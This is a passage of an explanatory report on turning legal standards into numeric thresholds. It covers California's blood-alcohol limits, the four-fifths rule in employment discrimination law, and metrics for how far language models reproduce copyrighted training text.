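# Turning legal and normative standards into quantitative evaluation thresholds

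## What does it mean to turn a standard into a threshold?

Laws and safety policies often set standards in general terms. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". United States copyright law uses the test of "substantial similarity" between works, and AI companies' safety policies refer to whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to a person trying to build a weapon. None of these phrases contains a number, but people who test AI systems need one to decide which scores are good enough. Turning a standard into a threshold means choosing something measurable to represent the standard and setting the value at which the verdict changes.

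The practice is much older than AI. Legislators wrote numbers into drunk-driving laws decades ago, and California's long argument over one such number shows most of the difficulties in a simple form.

### Rules and standards

A standard is a legal or ethical test stated in general terms and applied to each case by judgment. A rule is a test whose content is fixed in advance. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) gives a driving example in which a ban on exceeding 25 miles per hour is a rule and a ban on excessively high speeds in bad weather is a standard. The best-known standard in American law asks what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Rane points out that the average driver may occasionally text at the wheel, which a reasonable driver would not do. Surveying what people usually do is therefore not enough to determine what the standard requires.

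The usual account of when to prefer a rule or a standard comes from *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992). He distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. With a rule, this happens before people act, and with a standard, it happens afterwards. Either way, someone has to work out what conduct is desirable. The lawmaker does this once for a rule, which makes rules more work to write. Under a standard, everyone who wants to comply has to do it, as does every court that judges a past act, which makes standards more work to apply.

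Whether a rule saves money therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose that the research behind a speed limit costs $1 million, and that each dispute costs $500 more to resolve under a standard than under the limit. The limit is cheaper after 2,000 disputes, but setting one for a situation that arises twice in a generation would waste money. A rule also fits some cases badly. For example, a limit of 25 penalizes a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road but allows someone to drive at 24 on ice. Lawmakers can reduce these errors by adding detail, such as a lower limit for wet roads, but a more detailed rule costs more to work out in advance.

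Developers test many versions of an AI model on thousands of outputs each, and no jury could review them all, which favors rules. But standards are better suited to the wide variety of AI uses. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) argues that no uniform accuracy threshold could work across everything the AI Act counts as high-risk, and reports finding no adopted standard, guideline or case law that defines "appropriate".

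Applying a law takes judgment even when its text states a number. A speed limit, for example, doesn't specify whether a minute of speeding counts as one offense or many. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) describes an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues in which 52 programmers independently wrote code to enforce speed limits. Given the same driving data, the programs issued very different numbers and types of tickets, from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

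### From concept to verdict

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts one of their frameworks to AI. The framework starts with a background concept, meaning everything people understand by a word, and narrows it to an explicit definition. Researchers then build instruments from the definition and use them to produce measurements. Choosing an observable quantity to stand for the concept is called operationalization, and the quantity is a proxy. A legal threshold also needs a cut-off and a consequence. The full sequence is therefore concept, proxy, metric (the procedure that produces a figure for the proxy), threshold and verdict.

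California's drunk-driving law includes every step from a legal standard to a numerical threshold, starting with a concept that changed over time. The California Supreme Court's *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983) traces that concept from a 1913 statute that barred any "intoxicated person" from driving, when people had the grossly drunk driver in mind. Under later law, the question was whether alcohol had appreciably impaired a person's ability to drive as a prudent, sober person would. A perfect test for gross drunkenness would have measured the wrong thing under that later standard.

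Blood alcohol is a proxy for alcohol in the brain, which is what affects driving but, as the California Supreme Court explained in *People v. McNeal* (2009), cannot practically be measured. Most experts accept blood or breath alcohol as a good indication of brain alcohol once the body has finished absorbing the drink. The proxy is weaker during absorption, even if the laboratory's measurement is accurate.

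A threshold also needs a metric. A breath machine measures alcohol in breath and converts the result to blood alcohol by assuming that 2,100 milliliters of breath hold as much alcohol as 1 milliliter of blood. The actual ratio differs between people and within one person over time. An expert in an earlier California case put the range at 1,550 to 2,700. True blood alcohol equals the reading multiplied by the person's actual ratio and divided by 2,100. If two drivers both blow 0.10 percent, one with a ratio of 1,550 has a blood alcohol of about 0.074 percent, and one with a ratio of 2,700 has about 0.129 percent.

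The threshold was 0.10 percent when California adopted it in 1969, and the legislature lowered it to 0.08 in 1989. The change put a driver at 0.09 over the threshold, though the proxy and the machine were the same. In *Burg*, the California Supreme Court had already said that the science would support a figure below 0.10. The verdict also depends on the legal effect of crossing the threshold, and California has attached several different legal effects to it.

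In AI the early links are much less settled. Wallach and colleagues list some of the decisions involved in measuring how far a model reproduces its training data: whether a translation counts as near-verbatim, what sort of attack on the model the tester should consider, and whether a match of 30 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is enough or 50 are needed. Lawyers and engineers may not even mean the same thing by "memorization". Engineers have precise metrics for it, but Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* how outsiders stretched the term to cover a model's imitation of an artist's style, which those metrics do not measure.

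### Construct validity

Whether a number captures the concept is a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. Several kinds of evidence can support it.

Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups by counting linguistic patterns from a list, such as comparisons of a group to animals. The list lacks content validity if it leaves out patterns that the people concerned consider demeaning. One real list, for example, omitted the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational". The counts should also roughly agree with those from another sound instrument (convergent validity), and they should not simply track something different, such as hostile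 or negative language (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same two checks to mathematics. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should show some convergence, but convergence is not enough, because a shared flaw can also produce it. Bean and colleagues give an example of a flaw that a high score would hide. The AIME, a school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and success on them does not predict success with larger numbers.

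Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they measured, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article, so the percentages are approximate. The scarcity of uncertainty estimates and statistical tests matters most for thresholds. If the pass mark is 80 and nobody knows the margin of error, the difference between a score of 79 and a score of 81 may be due to chance.

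Wallach and colleagues argue that a measurement instrument validated in one setting needs to be checked again in another, and that high-stakes uses call for stronger evidence of validity.

### Baselines and the two kinds of error

A score also needs a baseline to compare it with. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the example of an app said to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could be about as accurate.

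Suppose that 10,000 people use such an app and 20 of them have melanoma. The program that always answers no is right 9,980 times, an accuracy of 99.8 percent, but it misses every cancer. A real detector that finds 18 of the 20 cancers and wrongly flags 4 percent of the healthy users, or about 399 people, has a lower accuracy of about 96 percent, even though it is the more useful program for finding cancer.

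The 399 are false positives, cases the test flags even though they lack the property, and the two missed cancers are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people flagged, here 4 percent. It does not measure the chance that a flagged person is healthy, which is 399 out of 417, or about 96 percent. People often confuse these two figures, which can reverse a conclusion.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a model that is compared with humans should match the average practitioner or the best one. The answer depends on how the model is used. They argue that an app that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should outperform the dermatologist, while a less accurate app may be acceptable if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

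### The error-cost rule

Where, then, should the cut-off go? Suppose a decision-maker can act or hold back, and the probability of a violation, given the evidence, is p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting goes wrong only if there is no violation, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back goes wrong only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

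p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold is 50 percent if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 5 percent (1/20) if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 95 percent if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. That ratio cannot be determined by measuring the model or the driver, so whoever sets the threshold takes a position, knowingly or not, on how bad each error is.

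In the melanoma example, a flag means an 18 in 417 chance of cancer, or about 4.3 percent. A ratio of 19 to 1 sets the threshold at 5 percent, so a doctor who accepted that ratio would not refer the patient on the flag alone. Referral starts to make sense when a miss is about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. In a clinic where 200 in 10,000 patients have melanoma, a flag from the same detector means a chance of about 31 percent, well above the threshold. The rule applies to probabilities, so a cut-off on a raw score has to take into account how common the violation is among the cases tested.

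The formula also works only if someone can put both errors on one scale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that doing this is ethically controversial when one error is a patient's death and the other is a burden on the health system. But any cut-off implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if nobody chose it. So does a plain accuracy score, which counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

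The judgment can also be made earlier, in choosing how to convert a measurement. *McNeal* recounts expert evidence to New Jersey's highest court that the true average breath ratio is probably nearer 2,300 than 2,100. Robert Borkenstein, who invented the breathalyzer, said that researchers chose the lower figure because they wanted to "err on the low side". For a driver with a ratio of 2,300, a reading of 0.08 means about 0.088 percent alcohol in the blood. The researchers had built a preference for misses over false alarms into the conversion factor, where few people would look for it.

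### One number in four roles

The cost of an error depends on what happens when the number comes up, and California uses blood alcohol in four ways.

A threshold can define the violation. Since 1981 it has been a crime in California to drive at or above a set blood-alcohol level, impaired or not. The legislature added this offense because defendants could escape conviction under the older law, whatever their blood-alcohol level, by raising a doubt about whether they were intoxicated. Some argued that the new statute conclusively presumed every driver over the limit to be intoxicated. The California Supreme Court answered by quoting a Washington decision on a similar law: "The statute does not presume, it defines." Richard Burg, whose test had shown 0.23 percent, objected that nobody can feel the difference between a legal 0.09 and an illegal 0.10. The court called this a claim that the statute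 was "void for preciseness" and rejected it.

A threshold can create a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that stands unless the other side disproves it. For California's older offense of driving under the influence, a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more raises a presumption that the driver was under the influence, according to the provision in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. A level below 0.05 percent raises a presumption that the driver was not. Between the two figures there is no presumption, and the jury may weigh the number with the other evidence.

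A threshold can also trigger closer review. Under the statute quoted in *People v. Wilson* (California, 2003), an officer may use a preliminary roadside breath test as "a further investigative tool" to help establish reasonable cause.

The same weakness in the metric has different consequences depending on how the law uses the number. In *People v. Bransford* (1994), drivers wanted to show that their own breath ratios differed from 2,100. The California Supreme Court held that this was irrelevant to the offense defined by the number, because the legislature had by then written a breath measurement into the definition. Justice Kennard, dissenting on the point, thought the majority had invented a new crime of driving with alcohol in the breath. Fifteen years later, in *McNeal*, the court held that evidence about varying ratios was admissible against the charge of driving under the influence,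 where the number only raises a presumption and the issue is actual impairment.

Juries have reached different results on whether a driver was over the numerical alcohol limit and whether he was under the influence. Donald Bransford tested at 0.09, and his jury convicted him of driving over the limit but acquitted him of driving under the influence. Timmie McNeal ran two red lights, slurred his speech and tested at 0.10. His jury convicted him of driving under the influence but could not agree on whether he was over the limit.

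Whether a number is sound therefore depends on the role it plays. As a trigger, it can produce many false alarms and still be useful, since each leads to little more than a second test. The same false alarms would be intolerable if each meant a conviction. A presumption falls between these two because the accused can correct the proxy's mistakes if they can get the evidence. Several California courts doubted that drivers could easily measure their own breath ratios. Once the number defines the offense, the accused can no longer correct such mistakes, and any argument about whether the number captures dangerous driving has to be made in the legislature.

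The same question of role arises for the four-fifths rule in American employment law, for the compute thresholds that single out AI models by how much computation was used to train them, and for the AI Act's accuracy requirement. Under the Act, if a provider follows a harmonized standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, its system is presumed to comply with the law. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to deal mostly with procedure, such as how to select and document metrics, and to leave the acceptable level of error to the provider, subject to later review by the authorities.

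## How did the four-fifths rule come to stand for disparate impact?

United States agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 to spot hiring practices that may disadvantage one group. The rule divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If the ratio is below 0.8, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of "adverse impact" and look more closely. Many software packages for checking AI models now calculate a similar ratio, and some call it "disparate impact", which is also the name of a body of discrimination law.

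### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court read it to cover practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than another. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful anyway. Congress added this kind of discrimination, called disparate impact, to the text of Title VII in 1991.

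The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to much of this law, describes how a case proceeds. The worker must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

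An impact ratio is relevant mainly to the first step, and it may not be enough to settle that step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that mostly nonwhite workers held the cannery jobs and mostly white workers held the other jobs. The Supreme Court required them to identify the specific hiring practice that caused the difference. A practice with a very low ratio can also be lawful. A fire department may use a strength test that few women pass if the job requires that strength and no equally effective test would exclude fewer women.

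### The agencies' rule of thumb

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted together. Under the EEOC's regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will "generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact". The same paragraph lists exceptions. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting program has attracted an unusual pool of applicants.

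The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which the agencies issued to explain the Guidelines, gives the example of an employer that hires 60 percent of white applicants, 51 percent of black applicants, 48 percent of Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three figures by 60 gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

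The agencies called the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" for directing their attention to serious discrepancies, not a legal definition of discrimination, and said that unlawful discrimination may exist whatever the size of the gap. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact is expected to produce evidence of validity, such as a study showing that test scores predict job performance. The ratio therefore determines when someone has to check whether the test is valid.

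### Size and chance

The ratio measures how large a gap is, but not whether chance could easily have produced it. A common way to check for chance is to divide the difference between two selection rates by its standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. In large samples, chance alone produces a z above 2 or below −2 about 5 percent of the time.

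Suppose an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.96, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But with an overall selection rate of 0.49, the standard error of the difference in rates is about 0.0071, so the gap of 0.02 gives a z of about 2.8. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. If a small firm instead selects 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, which fails the rule, but z is only about 0.9. Hiring one more woman and one fewer man would have made the rates equal.

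With groups this small, the ratio produces many false positives. If every applicant in two groups of ten has the same 50 percent chance of selection, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56 percent of the time. The agencies recognized this problem in an example where an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the black applicants would have had the higher rate. The EEOC document says that the agencies would not assume adverse impact from such figures alone.

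### Counting rejections instead

The result can also depend on whether the ratio compares acceptances or rejections. If a background check clears 98 percent of one group and 92 percent of another, the impact ratio is 0.94 and the check passes the four-fifths rule. But it rejects 2 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second, a fourfold difference.

The agencies used a similar case to explain why the rule is only a rule of thumb. In their example, an employer refuses to hire people with arrest records, which disqualifies 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The ratio of selection rates is about 0.94, above four-fifths, but Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies said they would treat the policy as having an adverse impact.

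The rule is especially lenient when almost everyone passes and strict when almost nobody does. If the top group's selection rate is 98 percent, another group's rate has to drop below 78.4 percent to fail, and by then its members are nearly 11 times as likely to be rejected. But selection rates of 2 percent and 1.5 percent fail the rule, although the rejection rates, 98 and 98.5 percent, are almost the same. The formula doesn't settle whether the harm lies in missing a scarce opportunity or in being screened out of a common one, so an evaluator has to decide.

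### Significance tests in court

The best-known judicial test for chance comes from a jury case, *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). The population of the Texas county in the case was 79 percent Mexican American, but over 11 years only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand jury service were Mexican American. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation (the usual spread around that number) of about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Supreme Court noted in a footnote that in large samples a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

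The Court applied the same arithmetic to hiring later that year in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a case about intentional discrimination. The district, near St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers over two school years, 15 of them black. In the whole area, 15.4 percent of teachers were black, which made the expected number 62 and the shortfall more than six standard deviations. Without the city of St. Louis, the figure was 5.7 percent, which made the expected number 23 and the shortfall less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for a decision on which area to use. The significance test still required judgment, since the choice of labor market could reverse its result.

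Courts also disagreed with the agencies about which stage of hiring to measure. Under the Guidelines, the agencies usually don't challenge individual parts of a selection process if its overall result, the "bottom line", shows no adverse impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed a written promotion exam, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted about 23 percent of the black candidates and 14 percent of the white ones. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this final result was no defense against a claim by black candidates who had failed the exam, because Title VII protects individuals. The same reasoning would apply to an automated résumé screen whose adverse impact doesn't show up in the overall hiring figures.

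The Supreme Court has not replaced the four-fifths rule with another fixed cut-off. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a plurality called the rule no more than a rule of thumb for courts and declined to say that any particular number of standard deviations would always suffice. The Court was later similarly flexible about statistical significance in securities law.

Some appeals courts have found a disparate impact even when selection rates satisfied the four-fifths rule. In *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), the Sixth Circuit accepted other statistical evidence against a police promotion exam whose results satisfied the rule. *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) involved a hair test for drugs, which about 1.3 percent of black police employees and 0.3 percent of white ones failed, so the ratio of their pass rates was about 0.99. The First Circuit held that the statistically significant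 difference was enough for the first step of the case, and it refused to require a minimum gap.

### The case for a simple ratio

The agencies did not rely mainly on significance tests because, as their EEOC document explains, such a test will often fail to confirm even a large, real difference when an employer selects few people. Suppose a firm hires 10 of 20 white applicants and 6 of 20 black applicants. The ratio of the black hiring rate to the white rate is 0.6, but z is only about 1.3, too low to be statistically significant. After five years of the same results, z for the combined data is about 2.9. An agency that waited for significance would have ignored the early years, while one that used the ratio would have asked for more records.

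Significance tests have the opposite weakness in very large samples. With 500,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50 and 49.8 percent produce a z of 2. A company that screens applicants with AI could have that many, and almost any difference between groups would then be statistically significant. The ratio still separates large gaps from small ones. It is also easy to calculate and explain, which matters when thousands of employers have to check themselves. These are good reasons to use it as a screen, provided that somebody looks at the sample size and the rejection rates before drawing a conclusion.

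### From rule of thumb to software metric

Computer scientists turned the four-fifths rule from a screening test into a definition of disparate impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces the change to a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues. That paper defined a data set as having disparate impact if the minority group's rate of favorable outcomes was 80% or less of the majority group's.

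Unlike the Guidelines, this definition treats the ratio as conclusive, whereas federal agencies generally regarded it as evidence, and it has no step for considering the employer's justification or alternatives. It also applies to any favorable outcome, not only jobs. It compares the minority group with the majority group instead of the most-selected group, which matters when the majority does worse. If 60 percent of a minority and 40 percent of the majority are selected, the 2015 formula gives 1.5, which indicates no disparate impact, while the Guidelines' formula divides 40 by 60 and gives 0.67. The boundary differs slightly too, since a ratio of exactly 0.80, like that of the Hispanic applicants in the agencies' four-group example, passes under the Guidelines and fails under the 2015 definition.

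Watkins and colleagues then looked at fairness toolkits, software that calculates measures of bias in a model's decisions. Toolkits with public download counts had been downloaded at least 600,000 times in total by February 2022. In AI Fairness 360, IBM called the metric the "disparate impact ratio" and suggested the 80 percent threshold, including in a tutorial on medical spending. The hiring company pymetrics described 0.8 in its Audit-AI toolkit as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas passed models that fell within a range of 0.8 to 1.25. It applied this range to other measures as well, such as the ratio of two groups' false positive rates, for which the Guidelines contain no such test.

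Microsoft's Fairlearn called the metric "selection rate ratio" and suggested no threshold. But researchers found that one data scientist had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, seen none and taken 80 percent from IBM's toolkit instead.

Some toolkits offered a "disparate impact remover", which alters the data to improve the ratio. Watkins and colleagues object that this equates a better ratio with the absence of discrimination. They are right that the ratio cannot establish liability, but they go too far in calling it irrelevant to a legal finding. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court noted that minority firefighters' pass rates on New Haven's promotion exams were about half those of white candidates, well below the 80 percent standard. The Court accepted that this disparity was enough to begin a disparate impact case, but held that it did not by itself justify throwing out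 the results.

### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, uses the ratio for disclosure. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor audit the tool each year, and must publish a summary that includes impact ratios. These cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Hispanic women, which the federal Guidelines do not require employers to compare. The city set no passing mark, so a published ratio of 0.5 does not by itself break this law.

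For tools that score applicants, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers would interview everyone in the top half, and the ratio can be much lower at the cut-off they use. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread and averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55 percent of the higher-scoring group and 45 percent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If an employer interviews only the top 5 percent of all applicants, it interviews about 6.3 percent of the higher-scoring group and 3.7 percent of the other, a ratio of about 0.6.

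Few employers have published audit reports or notices. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

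### The federal position since April 2025

Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that this makes it hard for the EEOC to bring cases over hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally, even though the agency's enforcement plan lists AI in hiring as a focus.

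In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office argues that liability for unequal results, without regard to likely intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race so that their numbers look right. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded its exam results because white candidates had done better. The Office would presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related, and it objects to the Guidelines' validation requirements, which include 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study. The opinion does not discuss the four-fifths ratio, but under its approach a worker who showed a low ratio would still have to prove both that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. The employer could defend any practice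 with a plausible connection to the job.

Former EEOC leaders dispute this reading. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that it ignores how the majority reconciled the ban on intentional discrimination with disparate impact. The concern about incentives is still serious for any such threshold, because an employer can raise its ratio by changing whom it hires without improving its test.

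The EEOC now plans to rescind the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives a projected date of November 2026 for the final action, which would take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. No final rescission had been reported by early December. The federal personnel office has already removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, according to the law firm NT Lakis. On December 8, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting large companies' annual figures on the race and sex of their workers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

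None of this changes Title VII. As the National Law Review article explains, workers and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims, and employers must still justify practices that cause such an impact. Rescission would remove the federal government's method for justifying those practices, and it is unclear whether courts would still find that method persuasive.

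## How is copying by a language model measured against "substantial similarity"?

Language models can reproduce passages from books and articles in their training data. Engineers measure this by looking for matching text or by calculating how likely a model is to produce a given passage. The broader test in copyright law is whether one work is substantially similar to the protected parts of another. The law sets no word count or percentage at which similarity becomes substantial.

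### The legal test

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) sets out what infringement requires in the United States. The copied material must be original expression. The copier must have had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to its protected elements, and no exception, such as fair use, can apply. Courts filter out ideas, facts and methods before they compare two works, because copyright does not protect them.

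How similar a copy must be to infringe depends on what remains after filtering. If a news article mostly reports facts, its protection is "thin" and only a nearly identical copy infringes. A novel with well-developed characters has "thick" protection, so a rewritten version can infringe even if it repeats none of the original sentences.

Ordinary people make part of the judgment about substantial similarity. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the test from *Sid & Marty Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977), which federal courts in the western states follow. Experts first compare objective elements such as plot and dialogue. If those elements are similar, an ordinary reasonable person decides whether the works have the same "total concept and feel". The federal appeals court in New York set out a more analytical test in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a software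 case, but it too ends with a judgment about the protected expression left after unprotected elements are removed.

Most engineering metrics use the reproduction of training text as a simpler proxy for substantial similarity. They differ in how long and how exact a match must be, and in how often the model must produce it.

### The 50-token match

The usual test starts with 100 tokens from a training document. The tester gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The model picks the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), so each passage has a single yes-or-no result.

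*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the field's minimum for a valid claim that a model has memorized a text. A capable model can finish a short, common phrase without having memorized any particular source, but it is very unlikely to produce 37 words of distinctive prose by chance.

The 50-token convention tests for evidence of memorization and has no basis in copyright law. A 20-word poem is too short to meet the threshold, even if a model recites it exactly. Reciting 50 tokens of the King James Bible meets the threshold, although nobody holds an American copyright in the text.

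Greedy decoding also misses passages that a model would often produce in normal use, when it chooses at random among several likely tokens. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an openly available model. The model's first choice was correct for 36 tokens in a row, but the correct 37th token was its second choice, so greedy decoding picked the wrong token and never returned to the passage. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole passage, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

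### The probability of a passage

Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring that chance directly. A model generates text one token at a time, so the probability of a 50-token continuation is the product of 50 probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability that the model produces the correct first token after the prompt, p₂ is the probability that it produces the correct second token after the prompt and the first token, and so on. If every token has a probability of 0.98, the whole 50-token continuation has a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. At 0.90 per token, the probability is about 0.5 percent, or one success in roughly 190 samples. Doubling the length to 100 tokens at 0.90 reduces it to 0.0027 percent.

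A tester can calculate the probability that the model will generate a passage, without drawing samples, by running the real passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

The result also shows how many attempts a user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. For a passage with a probability of 0.5 percent, about 600 attempts give a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once. Hayes and colleagues recommend no cut-off, because the acceptable risk depends on what text might be extracted. A company might tolerate the occasional leak of a stock phrase but not of a credit card number, which a thief could check by trying to use it.

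### Allowing small changes

An exact-match test misses a copy that differs from the original by one comma, a change that would hardly matter to an ordinary reader. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) accepts any continuation within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The probability of a near-verbatim copy is the sum of the probabilities of all such continuations.

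A passage has far too many near copies to check individually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it by at most two tokens. The researchers keep only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. This total is a lower bound on the probability of a near copy, because the method can miss some near copies but never counts a continuation that isn't one.

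One test compared ways of measuring copying on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, whose developers published that data. Greedy decoding with an exact match found 0.61 percent of the passages. Allowing five edits raised the figure to 1.62 percent. Using the model's output probabilities instead of greedy decoding, still with an exact match, gave 1.42 percent. Both changes together gave 2.57 percent, about four times the original figure. The rate for articles written after the model's training stayed close to zero.

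The difference can be larger for a single passage. In tests of Meta's Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages counted as extractable only when near matches were included. For 1,289 of them, the model could not produce the exact text, because at some point the correct token was not among the 40 that the sampling method considered. In one case the model had a 78 percent chance of producing a version that differed from the book only in the spacing around a dash.

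### Copying whole books

These rates are averages over many documents, but a copyright claim concerns a particular work. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested 14 models on 200 books separately. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated online without permission and that several developers used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that a model would produce the second half of the window when given the first.

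Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages in a random sample from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much of two other books falls within passages the model would reproduce with the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Probability of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
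|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
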